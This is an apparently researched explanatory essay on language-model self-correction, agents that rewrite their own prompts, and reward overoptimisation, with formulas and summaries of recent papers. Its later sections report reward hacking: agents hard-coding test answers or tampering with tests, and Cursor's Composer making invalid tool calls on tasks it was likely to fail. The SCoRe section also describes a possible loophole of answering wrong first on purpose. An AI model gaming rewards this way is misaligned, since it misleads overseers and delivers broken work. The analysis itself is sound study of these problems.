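Suppose that in each round a model corrects a wrong answer with probability a and changes a right answer to a wrong one with probability b. Its accuracy p stops changing at p = a/(a + b), and each round multiplies the distance from that level by 1 − a − b. If a = 0.2 and b = 0.05, accuracy settles at 80%, and each round removes a quarter of the remaining distance. A model that starts at 50% rises to 57.5% and then about 63%. A model that starts at 90% falls to 87.5% and then about 86%, even though it is four times as likely to fix a given wrong answer as to break a given right one.

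A revision raises accuracy only if a/b is greater than p/(1 − p). As Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption*, this requirement grows quickly with accuracy. At 75% accuracy, a has to be more than 3 times b, and at 95%, more than 19 times b.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same formula and tested it on eight older models over five rounds of revision. They estimated both rates from a single round, and the predicted accuracy curves fitted the measured ones well. When they artificially changed the starting accuracy, the final accuracy stayed the same. They call the resting point an upper bound, which is right only for models that start below it.

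The formula assumes that a and b stay constant from round to round. This is doubtful for a whole set of questions, because the easy mistakes get fixed first. Suppose half of a model's mistakes have a 50% chance of being fixed in each round, the other half are never fixed, and b is zero. Then a is 25% in the first round but only 17% in the second. The formula predicts accuracy will reach 100%, but half of the original mistakes will remain.

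In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026), GPT-3.5 fixed 27% of its mistakes on harder school mathematics problems in one attempt and 68% in up to three rounds. This is fairly close to the 61% expected if it fixed 27% of the remaining mistakes in each round. DeepSeek-Chat, the most accurate of the three models tested, fixed 5 of its 30 mistakes in one attempt and only 6 in up to three rounds, whereas a constant rate would give 12 or 13. Li suggests that stronger models make deeper mistakes, such as misreading the problem, which are harder to fix than arithmetic slips. However, the sample is small, and the repeated rounds used a different procedure from the single attempt.

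### What prompting alone achieves

In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that asking GPT-4 to review its answers to 200 school mathematics problems lowered the number of right answers from 191 to 183. They didn't report how many answers changed in each direction, but Reitich calculated that GPT-4 must have changed between 8 and 17 right answers to wrong ones, since only nine were wrong at the start. When Huang and colleagues used the answer key so that GPT-4 revised only its wrong answers, the number of right answers rose to 195.

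The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) found no earlier work in which prompted models succeeded at correcting their own answers in general tasks. Revision worked when reliable outside feedback was available. Some apparent successes had used the true answers during revision, and others had started from weak prompts that left plenty of room for improvement.

More recently, Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured both rates for 29 open-weight models on reading comprehension (BoolQ), school mathematics (GSM8K) and causal reasoning (Corr2Cause). Zhang measured only one round, so the resting points below are calculated from the formula and assume constant rates.

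| Model and task | Before | After | a | b | Resting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89% | 88% | 35% | 5% | 87% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 86% | 88% | 21% | 1% | 94% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17% | 43% | 35% | 19% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 80% | 86% | 48% | 4% | 92% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, Corr2Cause | 64% | 71% | 26% | 3% | 89% |

The two Llama models were equally good at fixing mistakes. The larger one lost accuracy because it started above the accuracy at which its revisions would level off, while the smaller one gained 26 points despite changing nearly a fifth of its right answers to wrong ones. Across all models, revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause.

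The rates also depend on the prompt. Zhang tried five revision prompts with 11 models on BoolQ, and all five lowered average accuracy. Pushing harder for a change increased the number of correct answers broken more than the number of wrong answers fixed. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 of its own working programs, and it broke 28 of them, or 100 when the prompt also included material from another model.

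Newer models correct themselves better where answers are easy to check. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on logic puzzles that ask for a set of true/false values satisfying a list of conditions. Revision raised DeepSeek V3.1's accuracy from 79% to 93% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%, and the five models changed almost no right answers to wrong ones. On the expert-level questions of Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro fixed 16% of its wrong answers but changed 27% of its right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy still rose from 34% to 35% because most of its answers were wrong to begin with.

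Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, have often gained less from self-correction. Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, found that repeated revision improved o3-mini by 3.4 points and Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.6, left o4-mini unchanged and made GPT-5 worse. The benchmark study *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* also found that self-correction gave reasoning models limited gains and took a lot of time. This is likely because these models already revise their work before giving a first answer, as Stav and colleagues suggest.

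In Liu and Meng's tests, revision was harmless only for models that broke fewer than 0.5% of their right answers. The formula gives about the same limit for a model that has 95% accuracy and fixes 10% of its mistakes, but this isn't a general threshold. A prompt telling GPT-4o-mini to verify its answer first cut the share of right answers it broke from 2% to zero and turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2. Liu and Meng think that getting a model to fix more of its wrong answers probably requires training.

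### Why copying good corrections isn't enough

The obvious way to train self-correction is to have the model imitate examples of successful revisions. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) compares this approach with its own method, SCoRe, using Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH, a set of competition-style problems. The table converts the paper's figures into the two rates.

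| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 10% | 30% |
| Imitating successful revisions (STaR) | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12% | 35% |
| STaR, plus examples of keeping a right answer | 53.6% | 54.0% | 6% | 4% |
| Imitating made-up pairs of a wrong and a right answer | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11% | 7% |
| Made-up pairs, plus examples of keeping a right answer | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
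| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14% | 2% |

In the basic STaR data, every first answer is wrong, so the model never sees an example of leaving a right answer alone. Adding such examples made the model spoil fewer right answers, but also made it less likely to fix mistakes. Adding them to the made-up pairs stopped the model from correcting anything, which Kumar and colleagues call "behaviour collapse". In the formula, a and b are then both zero, so accuracy doesn't change.

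Imitation also suffers from distribution shift, because the examples contain the original model's mistakes and training changes which mistakes the model makes. During training on made-up pairs, the model got steadily better at correcting a fixed set of old answers but worse at correcting its own new ones. Similarly, in programming, a model trained on such pairs repaired 59.8% of another model's broken programs, close to SCoRe's 60.6%, but when it revised its own programs, accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%.

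On-policy reinforcement learning removes the distribution shift, because the model practises on mistakes it is currently making. It doesn't prevent collapse, though. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded only the second answer, both answers improved, but the model soon stopped changing its first answer. A model can earn the full reward on the training problems by getting the first answer right and repeating it, without learning to revise. This strategy fails on new problems, where the first answer is more often wrong.

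### How SCoRe rewards improvement

In the first of its two training stages, SCoRe rewards only the second answer and uses a strong KL penalty to keep the first answer close to what the original model would have written. The model can't raise its reward by improving its first answers, so it has to learn to revise them.

The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second:

bonus = α × (second reward − first reward)

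With the usual rewards of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and with α = 2, the second answer earns 3 if it fixes a mistake, 1 if it keeps a right answer, 0 if it stays wrong and −2 if it replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Repeating the first answer never earns the bonus, which weakens the incentive to collapse.

The bonus creates a possible loophole. Including the reward for the first answer, a model earns 3 for fixing a mistake and 2 for being right twice. For any α above 1, as Kumar and colleagues recommend, a model trained to maximize this total could do best by giving a wrong answer first and then correcting it. This does not appear to have happened on MATH, where the first answer was right 60.0% of the time with or without the bonus.

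Both parts of the method helped. Accuracy rose 4.4 points from the first answer to the second with SCoRe, 2.6 without the bonus and 2.2 without the first stage. Most of the improvement over the untrained model came from breaking right answers less often. With that change alone, revision would still have raised accuracy by about 2.5 points. If SCoRe had only fixed wrong answers more often, revision would have lowered accuracy by about 12 points. In programming, with Gemini 1.0 Pro, the extra gain came mainly from fixing more mistakes. Revision raised accuracy from 53.7% to 56.7% before training and from 52.4% to 64.6% after.

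A fair test of SCoRe also compares it with ordinary reinforcement learning that trains only a single answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 61.8% on MATH on the first attempt, so SCoRe's final 64.4% is only 2.6 points better, or 13 of the 500 test problems, and requires two answers per problem instead of one. The second answer may still be a good use of computing time. With a total of 32 answers per problem, a majority vote over independent answers gained 7.4 points, while generating 16 answers, revising each once, and then voting gained 10.5.

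If SCoRe's rates held over repeated revisions, accuracy would settle at about 86%. This is an extrapolation, because Kumar and colleagues trained the model for only one revision, and they caution that later rounds may work less well.

### Learning to check before revising

Two methods from 2025, S2R and ReVISE, explicitly train the checking step. Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, describe S2R as a two-stage method that uses reinforcement learning to train a verifier and a corrector. They say that ReVISE trains a model to verify its own work, and that it also revealed conditions in which refinement makes the output worse.

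A simple calculation shows why checking matters. Suppose the model flags a fraction d of its wrong answers and a fraction f of its right ones, then tries the flagged questions again and succeeds with probability s. Then a = ds and b = f(1 − s), and the resting point is

ds / (ds + f(1 − s))

If d = 0.8, f = 0.1 and s = 0.5, accuracy tends to 89%, well above the 50% success rate of a new attempt. If the model flags right and wrong answers equally often, accuracy tends to s, so checking is no better than making one new attempt. In practice, the questions the model got wrong tend to be harder, so s is lower for them and accuracy settles below these values.

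Models seem worse at spotting mistakes in their own text than in text from other sources. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) reports that models flagged an error more often when the same claim was presented as someone else's. Telling a model to distrust itself helped less. The experiments had only about 30 tasks per setting.

Reinforcement learning can't strengthen corrections that a model almost never makes. In *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied GRPO to three models on mathematics problems in Korean, in which the models reason poorly. Accuracy rose by only 0.2 to 3.4 points. The researchers then gave each trained model problems it had initially got wrong, along with its wrong solutions. The models corrected 2% to 10% of these solutions in five of the six combinations of model and dataset.

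The exception is the sixth combination, in which Qwen3-8B, a model already trained to reason, corrected 29% of its mistakes on one dataset. Kim and colleagues found that reinforcement learning worked much better after they trained the models on solutions that moved gradually from English to Korean. They conclude that the models already had the reasoning ability and needed help applying it to Korean. The results don't show whether the training converged on a useful kind of self-correction, because the test included only wrong answers and couldn't measure b.

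### Settling on an answer

A model that repeatedly revises its answer often settles on one, but not necessarily a good one. In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked a 7-billion-parameter model to remove bias or toxic language from its answers. Multiple-choice answers usually stopped changing after one round, and toxicity in written text levelled off after about six rounds on average. The model's uncertainty fell over the rounds, which the researchers propose as the reason the answers settled.

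When they instead gave the model immoral instructions in every round, its internal activity settled into a pattern associated with toxic text. A single immoral instruction after several moral ones immediately made this pattern markedly more toxic. The process converged on whatever behavior the instructions described. Factual questions are harder because an instruction to "be correct" doesn't specify which answer is correct.

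### What the convergence proofs assume

In *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, Tan and Hong (2025) give a proof that self-correction moves towards a stable distribution of answers. They assume that training has found the best possible policy, that the reward for a revision is the increase in some quality score, and that the pretrained model satisfies a symmetry condition. SCoRe's full reward does not meet the assumption about the reward, although its bonus has the required form.

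They prove that the KL divergence between the distribution of answers and its resting distribution never increases. This is true of any process with a resting distribution in which the next answer depends only on the current one, whatever the reward, so it is true of the fix-and-break model for any constant a and b. The untrained Gemini model in Kumar and colleagues' experiment had a fix rate of 10% and a break rate of 30%. Repeated revision would therefore lower its accuracy steadily from 53% towards 24%, which is consistent with the theorem.

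Tan and Hong argue that the resting distribution usually favours better answers. But in their formula, an answer's share also grows with how common it is in the training data, so a common mistake can have a larger share than a rare correct answer. They also give a limit on how long the model takes to reach a good answer, but it assumes that revision improves every bad answer on average. Huang and colleagues' experiment called that assumption into question.

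Petrova and Vejsiu make stronger claims, and their proofs have serious errors. They try to explain why adding the word "Wait" helps a model notice its own mistakes. In their theory, ρ measures how strongly an error grows as the text continues, and κ measures how strongly the added word disturbs the model's internal state. They state in their theorem that the word works only if κ is above (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), but in the proof they derive that κ must be below it. By their own account, models overlook their mistakes only when ρ is at least 1. The threshold is then zero or negative, so any added word that disturbed the model's internal state at all would work.

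Another of their theorems is that training a verifier and a corrector with reinforcement learning is stable only if a measure of interference between the two is below 1. They get this limit by setting the curvature of both training objectives to 1, which they justify by saying the updates are small, but the size of the updates doesn't determine the curvature. If both curvatures were 0.25, the same argument would put the limit at 0.25. Even with the right limit, the theorem would show only that training settles near some optimum of its objective, and the revised answers could still be wrong.

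## Can an agent correct itself by rewriting its instructions and notes?

An agent can learn from outcomes without changing its weights. After a failed attempt, a language model writes down what went wrong, and the agent reads that note in its prompt before it tries again. Researchers often call this verbal reinforcement learning. An early example was Reflexion, which Noah Shinn and colleagues introduced in 2023.

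An agent that rewrites its own instructions and notes can improve greatly within a few hundred attempts. But later rewrites often make it worse, and tests on a few dozen tasks tend to overstate the improvement.

### Changing text instead of weights

In a typical version of the loop, the agent attempts a batch of tasks using its current text, which may be an instruction, a set of notes or a workflow that divides the job among several copies of the model. A model, often the same one, then reads the outcomes and proposes changes, and a rule determines whether they are kept.

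A written critique contains far more information than a reward of 0 or 1, so the loop needs few examples. *SELFOP* (Ullah, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) raised a coding agent's success rate from 38% to 55% using 128 training tasks, whereas several of the forecasting experiments described earlier needed thousands of questions. People can also read the changes, and the method works on models whose weights the developer can't access.

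The main drawback is that a rewrite has no step size to shrink. The rain forecaster from the first section removes a tenth of its error each day, but an instruction such as "report a symptom only if the note names it" is either in the prompt or not. Adding it can change the answers to many tasks at once.

Ullah and colleagues' nearest substitute is to keep a suggested improvement only if it comes up in at least 20% of a batch's 16 tasks. Without this filter, the model that edited the instructions accepted both suggestions in 78% of contradictory pairs, and the instructions grew from 122 words to 2,612 in 14 steps. Stricter thresholds, including 40% for improvements, cut the success rate on test tasks from 48% to 35%. The threshold controls how many changes are accepted, but not how large an effect each one has.

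### Seven rounds of rewriting a medical prompt

*Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection* (Cagan, Fard and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that rewrites its own prompt for finding symptoms in doctors' notes. Llama 3.1 70B both classified the notes and rewrote the prompt, which at first contained only the symptom's name. The researchers used 400 notes labelled by clinicians, 200 for development and 200 for validation.

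In each round, the system measured its sensitivity (the share of true cases it found) and its specificity (the share of non-cases it left unflagged). It then wrote an explanation of each error that lowered whichever measure was below target, and revised the prompt. The table gives F1 scores on the validation notes. F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and the share of flagged notes that are true cases, and a perfect score is 1.

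| | Shortness of breath | Chest pain | Brain fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 23% | 12% | 3% |
| Round 1 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.25 |
| Round 7 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| With a guiding agent | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Version chosen afterwards | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.25 |

Sensitivity for brain fog, a symptom of Long COVID, swung between 1.0 and 0.0. In rounds 3 and 6 the system found no cases, yet its accuracy was between 95% and 97%.

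This is possible because 3% of 200 notes is only six cases. A keyword list that flagged every note had an F1 of 0.058, which confirms the count, since six true cases and 194 false alarms give 12/(12 + 194) = 0.058. A system that never reports brain fog is right about the other 194 notes, so its accuracy is 97%. A system that misses all six cases and raises four false alarms is still 95% accurate. Finding one more case raises sensitivity by about 17 percentage points but accuracy by only half a point.

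A typical swing began with a revision that tightened the criteria to remove false alarms but also removed true cases. The next revision then overcorrected in the other direction. Cagan and colleagues describe the instability as inversely proportional to prevalence, but the F1 scores only partly fit this. Shortness of breath, the most common symptom, lost 45% of its score by round 7, while chest pain, which was less common, lost 17%.

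The researchers tried two remedies. The first was a guiding agent that told the system to abandon its current approach whenever a round brought no improvement. For brain fog, this produced the prompt with the best F1 on the development notes, 0.47, but that prompt found none of the validation cases. For the other two symptoms, the best guided prompts did better than the unguided prompts from round 7, so the guiding agent clearly did harm only for brain fog, which had six cases to learn from.

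The second remedy let all seven rounds finish and then picked the prompt with the best F1 on the development notes. This prevented the collapse, and CLAI's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026) recommends letting such a process run and then picking the best outcome. But the selector picked round 1 for all three symptoms, so it prevented the collapse by discarding every later rewrite.

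The test of the selected prompts used fresh data, because the selector saw only the development notes. But six cases are too few for a precise score. An F1 of 0.25 could mean finding one case with one false alarm, or finding all six with 36 false alarms. Round 2 scored 0.44 for brain fog, but the researchers identified it as the best round using the same validation notes that produced the score, so that figure is probably too high.

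### Which lessons to keep

An agent that stores a lesson after every mistake will eventually store some that contradict each other or no longer apply. *Closing the Feedback Loop* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters for predicting share prices. A 235-billion-parameter model looked at a 20-day price chart for one of five large American companies and predicted whether the price would rise or fall over the next five days. Other models wrote lessons from outcomes in 2013–2016, and the researchers tested the agent on 2017.

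| Treatment of lessons | Directions predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| No lessons | 51.2% |
| Keep every lesson | 46.3% |
| Score lessons and rewrite them in place | 51.1% |
| Full curation | 56.5% |

With full curation, each lesson has a log of when it helped or hurt. A critic model fills in the log by comparing the agent's reasoning with and without the lessons. Lessons that keep failing are removed from the prompt but kept in storage with their logs, because the conditions they suit may return. Higher-level notes determine which lesson applies when two conflict, and when the agent should hold back. Rewriting a lesson in place loses this history, because the evidence was about the old wording.

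The results are good evidence that uncurated lessons can hurt, but weaker evidence that curation produces a useful forecaster. Share prices mostly rose in this period, and the comparison doesn't include a forecaster that always predicts a rise. The models that wrote and curated the lessons were also trained long after 2017, so they may have known something about the test year. Cui and colleagues cite similar findings from SkillsBench, a benchmark of written instructions for agents, where curated instructions raised success rates by 16.2 points on average and instructions that the models wrote for themselves lowered them by 1.3.

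### The same workflow can win and then lose

In *Recursive Self-Improvement Through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a 27-billion-parameter model repeatedly rewrote a workflow for a team of agents. The workflow tells a lead agent which helpers to call, in what order, and what each must report back. The same model played every role in the team and judged the results. Two stronger models outside the loop made six judgments per round, comparing the team's work with what the 27-billion-parameter model produced without a workflow.

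Within 20 rounds, the loop produced a workflow that won all six judgments on 11 of the 12 research tasks. But sharp regressions often followed strong rounds. Lee and colleagues counted a reversal whenever a task went from at least five wins to at most one, or vice versa. Reversals followed 22% of edits that changed up to 5% of the text and 32% of edits that changed more than 30%. Across all their set-ups, the correlation between the size of an edit and the change in wins was never stronger than 0.12, so changing fewer words does not reliably lead to a smaller change in performance.

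On one finance task, the workflow was the same in rounds 16 and 17. In round 16 it won all six judgments. In round 17 it lost all six, because it kept checking the same log file until a safeguard stopped it. Each workflow ran only once per round, so we can't tell from the experiment whether a loss came from a bad edit or from chance. A loop that rejects a workflow after one bad run may discard a good one.

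### Why the best of many versions looks too good

Suppose a loop tests several rewrites on a small set of questions and keeps the one with the highest score. The winner is likely to be one that got lucky on those questions, so its score overstates how good it is. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, calculate the size of the effect. Let s be the spread in the rewrites' true quality and e the typical random error in each score, both as standard deviations. With normally distributed errors and fresh questions, the measured gain of the best rewrite is too high by an average of

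κ × e²/√(s² + e²)

Here κ is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.03 for four rewrites and 1.77 for 16.

If all the rewrites are equally good, then s = 0 and the overstatement is κe. Suppose that, for any two rewrites, only one gets the right answer on 16% of questions. With 16 questions, e is √(0.08/16), or about 7 percentage points. The highest-scoring of four rewrites will look about 7 points better than it is, and the highest-scoring of 16 rewrites about 12 or 13 points better. With 256 questions, the overstatement for four rewrites falls below 2 points.

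An agent can accept harmful rewrites in the same way. If a rewrite lowers accuracy by 5 points and the measured change has a standard error of 5 points, the rewrite will still appear to improve accuracy about 16% of the time. When it does, the apparent gain averages 2.6 points.

Hu and Tang had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for classifying questions and solving school math problems, and scored every rewrite on 600 held-out questions. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites were better than the version they would replace. In their preregistered study, the final version scored higher on the questions used to select it than on the held-out questions. The gap was 13 to 20 points with 16 selection questions and 1 to 5 points with 256.

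The effect also appears in more elaborate systems. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) used GEPA, a popular prompt optimiser, with 24 validation tasks. The agent's reward rose by 0.202 on those tasks, from 0.672 to 0.874, and by 0.079 on 500 held-out tasks. The new prompt was better, but the improvement was about 60% smaller on the held-out tasks than on the validation tasks.

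### Acceptance tests, old versions and stopping rules

Hu and Tang tried stricter tests for accepting a rewrite, but none did better over whole runs than accepting any measured improvement. They tried significance tests, a rule that picks a rewrite on half of the questions and confirms it on the other half, and a threshold that takes into account how often rewrites are harmful.

They suggest this may happen because a version that won partly by luck keeps its inflated score when the loop reuses the same questions, so later rewrites face a higher threshold. That threshold may keep out harmful changes, but it may also keep out good ones. The experiment doesn't isolate this effect.

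Held-out questions are more useful for measuring progress than for guiding it. Scoring the original and current versions on 64 questions not used for selection removed the average bias in the reported gain. A single estimate was still off by about 6 points, so a reported gain of 5 points on this test is weak evidence of improvement. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) instead compares each validation gain with the gain expected from luck alone. In its two examples, a validation gain of 1.3 points was well below that level, while a gain of 6.0 points was above it and came with a 4.4-point gain on the test set.

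Keeping old versions takes little storage, because they are only text, and lets the agent undo a bad round. It is less useful for finding a better version that the loop passed over. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) examined 12 runs of prompt optimisation for detecting toxic text in several languages. On 1,000 test examples, the best prompt in each archive seemed to beat the one the optimiser had returned by 0.021 on average. When the researchers picked the best prompt on half of the examples and compared it with the returned prompt on the other half, the difference was −0.001.

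A loop can also stop once its proposals are mostly noise. Ullah and colleagues label each surviving suggestion as either new or already covered by the instructions. If K suggestions survive and a fraction p of them are new, they compute

z = (p − p₀)/√(p₀(1 − p₀)/K)

The noise floor p₀ is the fraction of suggestions that still look new after progress has ended, which they estimated at 0.073. With ten suggestions, two new ones give z = 1.5 and one gives z = 0.3. The loop calculates z over a moving window of three steps and stops when z stays below 1 for three steps in a row.

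This rule picked step 8, and the agent solved 55% of the 80 test tasks with that step's instructions. The step with the best score on 40 validation tasks was step 11, which led to 51% on the test tasks, and the best step in hindsight led to 56%. The rule's advantage over validation is only three tasks, so it could easily be chance. The rule does avoid running the agent on validation tasks at every step, when each attempt can take half an hour. But Ullah and colleagues estimated the noise floor from ten earlier runs that did use validation, so a new kind of task might need similar runs first.

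A flat or falling validation score can be a reason to simplify a prompt rather than stop. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026), an optimiser added mathematical advice to a prompt. Training accuracy rose from 60% to 66.7%, but validation accuracy fell slightly, from 51.1% to 50.2%. The optimiser spent the rest of the run simplifying. The prompt it finally chose had no validation score, but it got 52.0% on the 150-question test, compared with 49.3% for the prompt with the best validation score, a difference of four questions.

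### Training the weights on what the notes taught

Written lessons take up space in the prompt and help only while they are there. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Experiential Reinforcement Learning*, use them as a temporary aid during training:

1. The model attempts a task and receives a reward and written feedback from the environment.
2. If the attempt went badly, the model writes a reflection on how to improve. It can draw on a stored reflection that led to success before.
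3. It tries again with the reflection in its prompt. The second attempt's reward also counts as the reward for the reflection.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the weights using both attempts and the reflection.
5. The model also learns to imitate successful second attempts from the original prompt alone, without the reflection.

Because of the last step, the finished model works without notes or a second attempt. Unlike the self-correction in the previous section, the revision is based on real feedback about the first attempt.

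Shi and colleagues compared this method with ordinary RLVR, using GRPO and roughly equal compute for both. On Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model reached a reward of 0.87 with reflection and 0.06 without it. A 7-billion-parameter Olmo model reached 0.20 with reflection and 0.04 without it. The largest gains on the other two tasks were 0.27 on FrozenLake, another grid puzzle, and 0.11 on HotpotQA.

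The models had to work out the rules of the two puzzles themselves, which probably explains why reflection helped so much on Sokoban. A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all fail, but a reflection that leads to even one success gives it something to imitate. HotpotQA gives partial credit for partly correct answers, so the model could already learn more from ordinary training.

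Training the weights on the successful second attempts brings back the problem of off-policy data, because the model wrote those attempts with a reflection in its prompt but learns to produce them without one. Shi and colleagues warn that off-policy data can add instability, and they use clipping, a KL penalty and importance ratios to limit it.

Lee and colleagues also use the workflows they found to train the model's weights. The model practises with the best workflow for each task, then trains on its best attempts with the workflow removed from the prompt. After two cycles, judges preferred its work to the original model's 69.9% of the time on three new tasks. Its average score on a benchmark of machine-learning research rose from 1.58 to 2.40 out of 10 because it finished 50 of 60 papers instead of 31. The average score of the finished papers fell from 3.07 to 2.88.

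## What if the measured outcome is not the one that matters?

A coding model can pass a set of tests by fixing the program or by writing code that just returns the answers the tests check for. If passing earns 1 and failing earns 0, both approaches earn the same reward, but only the repaired program is useful. This gap between the reward and the designers' aim is usually called reward misspecification, and exploiting it is called reward hacking. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports that current agents often hard-code answers in this way or tamper with the tests.

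Noise in the reward is a different problem from a misspecified reward. Suppose unreliable tests randomly fail 10% of good programs and pass 10% of bad ones. Good programs then earn 0.9 on average and bad ones 0.1, so the average update still favours good programs and the noise only slows learning. More data averages out the noise, but when the reward is misspecified, more data makes training better at finding cases where the reward differs from the outcome that matters.

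Suppose honest attempts produce a working program 70% of the time, while hard-coding always passes the tests but never produces a working program. At first, the model hard-codes in 1% of rollouts. The average reward for hard-coding is 0.3 higher. If the KL penalty has strength 0.1 and is measured from the latest policy, each round multiplies the odds of hard-coding by e^(0.3/0.1), or about 20, according to the formula for sharpening.

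| Round | Hard-coded | Passes the tests | Really works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 70% | 69% |
| 1 | 17% | 75% | 58% |
| 2 | 80% | 94% | 14% |
| 3 | 99% | nearly 100% | 1% |

A team that watched only the pass rate would think this run was going very well.

An unreliable test's errors behave like noise because each one is new and random. A reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer, repeats its error whenever it scores the same answer. Training can therefore find the answers that the reward model overrates and produce more of them.

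### The curve that rises and then falls

To measure how much damage this does, researchers need to know the true reward, and asking people to judge thousands of answers is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used its comparisons of pairs of answers to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then trained a language model to score well on a proxy, and tracked its score from the gold model as well.

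The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose, reached a peak and then fell, a pattern they call overoptimisation. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the policy before training, the gold score under reinforcement learning closely followed

R = d(α − β log d)

Here α controls how quickly the true reward rises and β how strongly the curve bends down. Setting the derivative, α − β log d − β, to zero puts the peak at

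d* = e^(α/β − 1)

The true reward peaks at βd*, when the distance is d*, and falls back to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. With made-up values of α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the reward peaks at 1.5 when d = 7.4, and the gain is gone by d = 20. If β is 0.15 instead, the peak moves to d = 20 and the reward there is twice as high. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models had a lower β and almost the same α, so a somewhat better proxy can allow much more training before the true reward starts to fall. The formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

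They also tested best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its curve has a simpler form, d(α − βd), which peaks at d = α/(2β). They chose this form using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any that the reward model saw in training. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model will keep giving longer answers higher scores after extra length has stopped helping. Random errors in the proxy don't explain the fall. If the proxy score is the true reward plus an independent error, and the reward and the error are normally distributed with equal variance, the true reward would keep rising, at half the rate of the proxy score.

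Language models can also learn directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall with this method, using GPT-4's judgements as the true reward. A quadratic in d fitted about as well as Gao and colleagues' formula, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the rise and fall. Correcting the training objective for length did not remove the problem.

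Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a policy should move for a given amount of preference data. In their simplified model, the gain in true reward is at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread in the quality of answers, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Increasing the number of relevant comparisons, pM, from a thousand to a million raises the useful divergence from 7.6 to 14.5, and the largest possible gain by only 38%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the square root of log M fitted the results well. The bound only says that moving further stops helping, though. It doesn't explain why the true reward goes down.

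All these experiments use a model as the final judge, so they can't measure the difference between the answers people mark as better and the answers that are good for them, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, trains its coding model, Composer, using rewards that come from the people who use its product. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe this training in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026). They argue that simulated training environments reproduce a programmer's computer much better than they reproduce the programmer.

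1. People work with the current version of Composer, and the editor records how they respond to it.
2. The system turns these interactions, which run to billions of tokens, into rewards.
3. The training program calculates an update from the rewards and applies it to the model's weights.
4. The new version takes a set of tests, including the company's own benchmark. If it has not become significantly worse, it replaces the old one.

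One cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. The speed also keeps the data almost fully on-policy, which avoids some of the problems with stale rollouts. The rewards are noisy, and each update needs a large batch.

Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different users. Edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the model responded 10.3% faster. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measures also closely resemble the rewards, so we would expect them to improve even if the code did not. For example, a bad edit can stay in a codebase because nobody has noticed what is wrong with it.

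The loop also went wrong twice. In one case, Cursor at first discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid call to a tool for reading files or running commands. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

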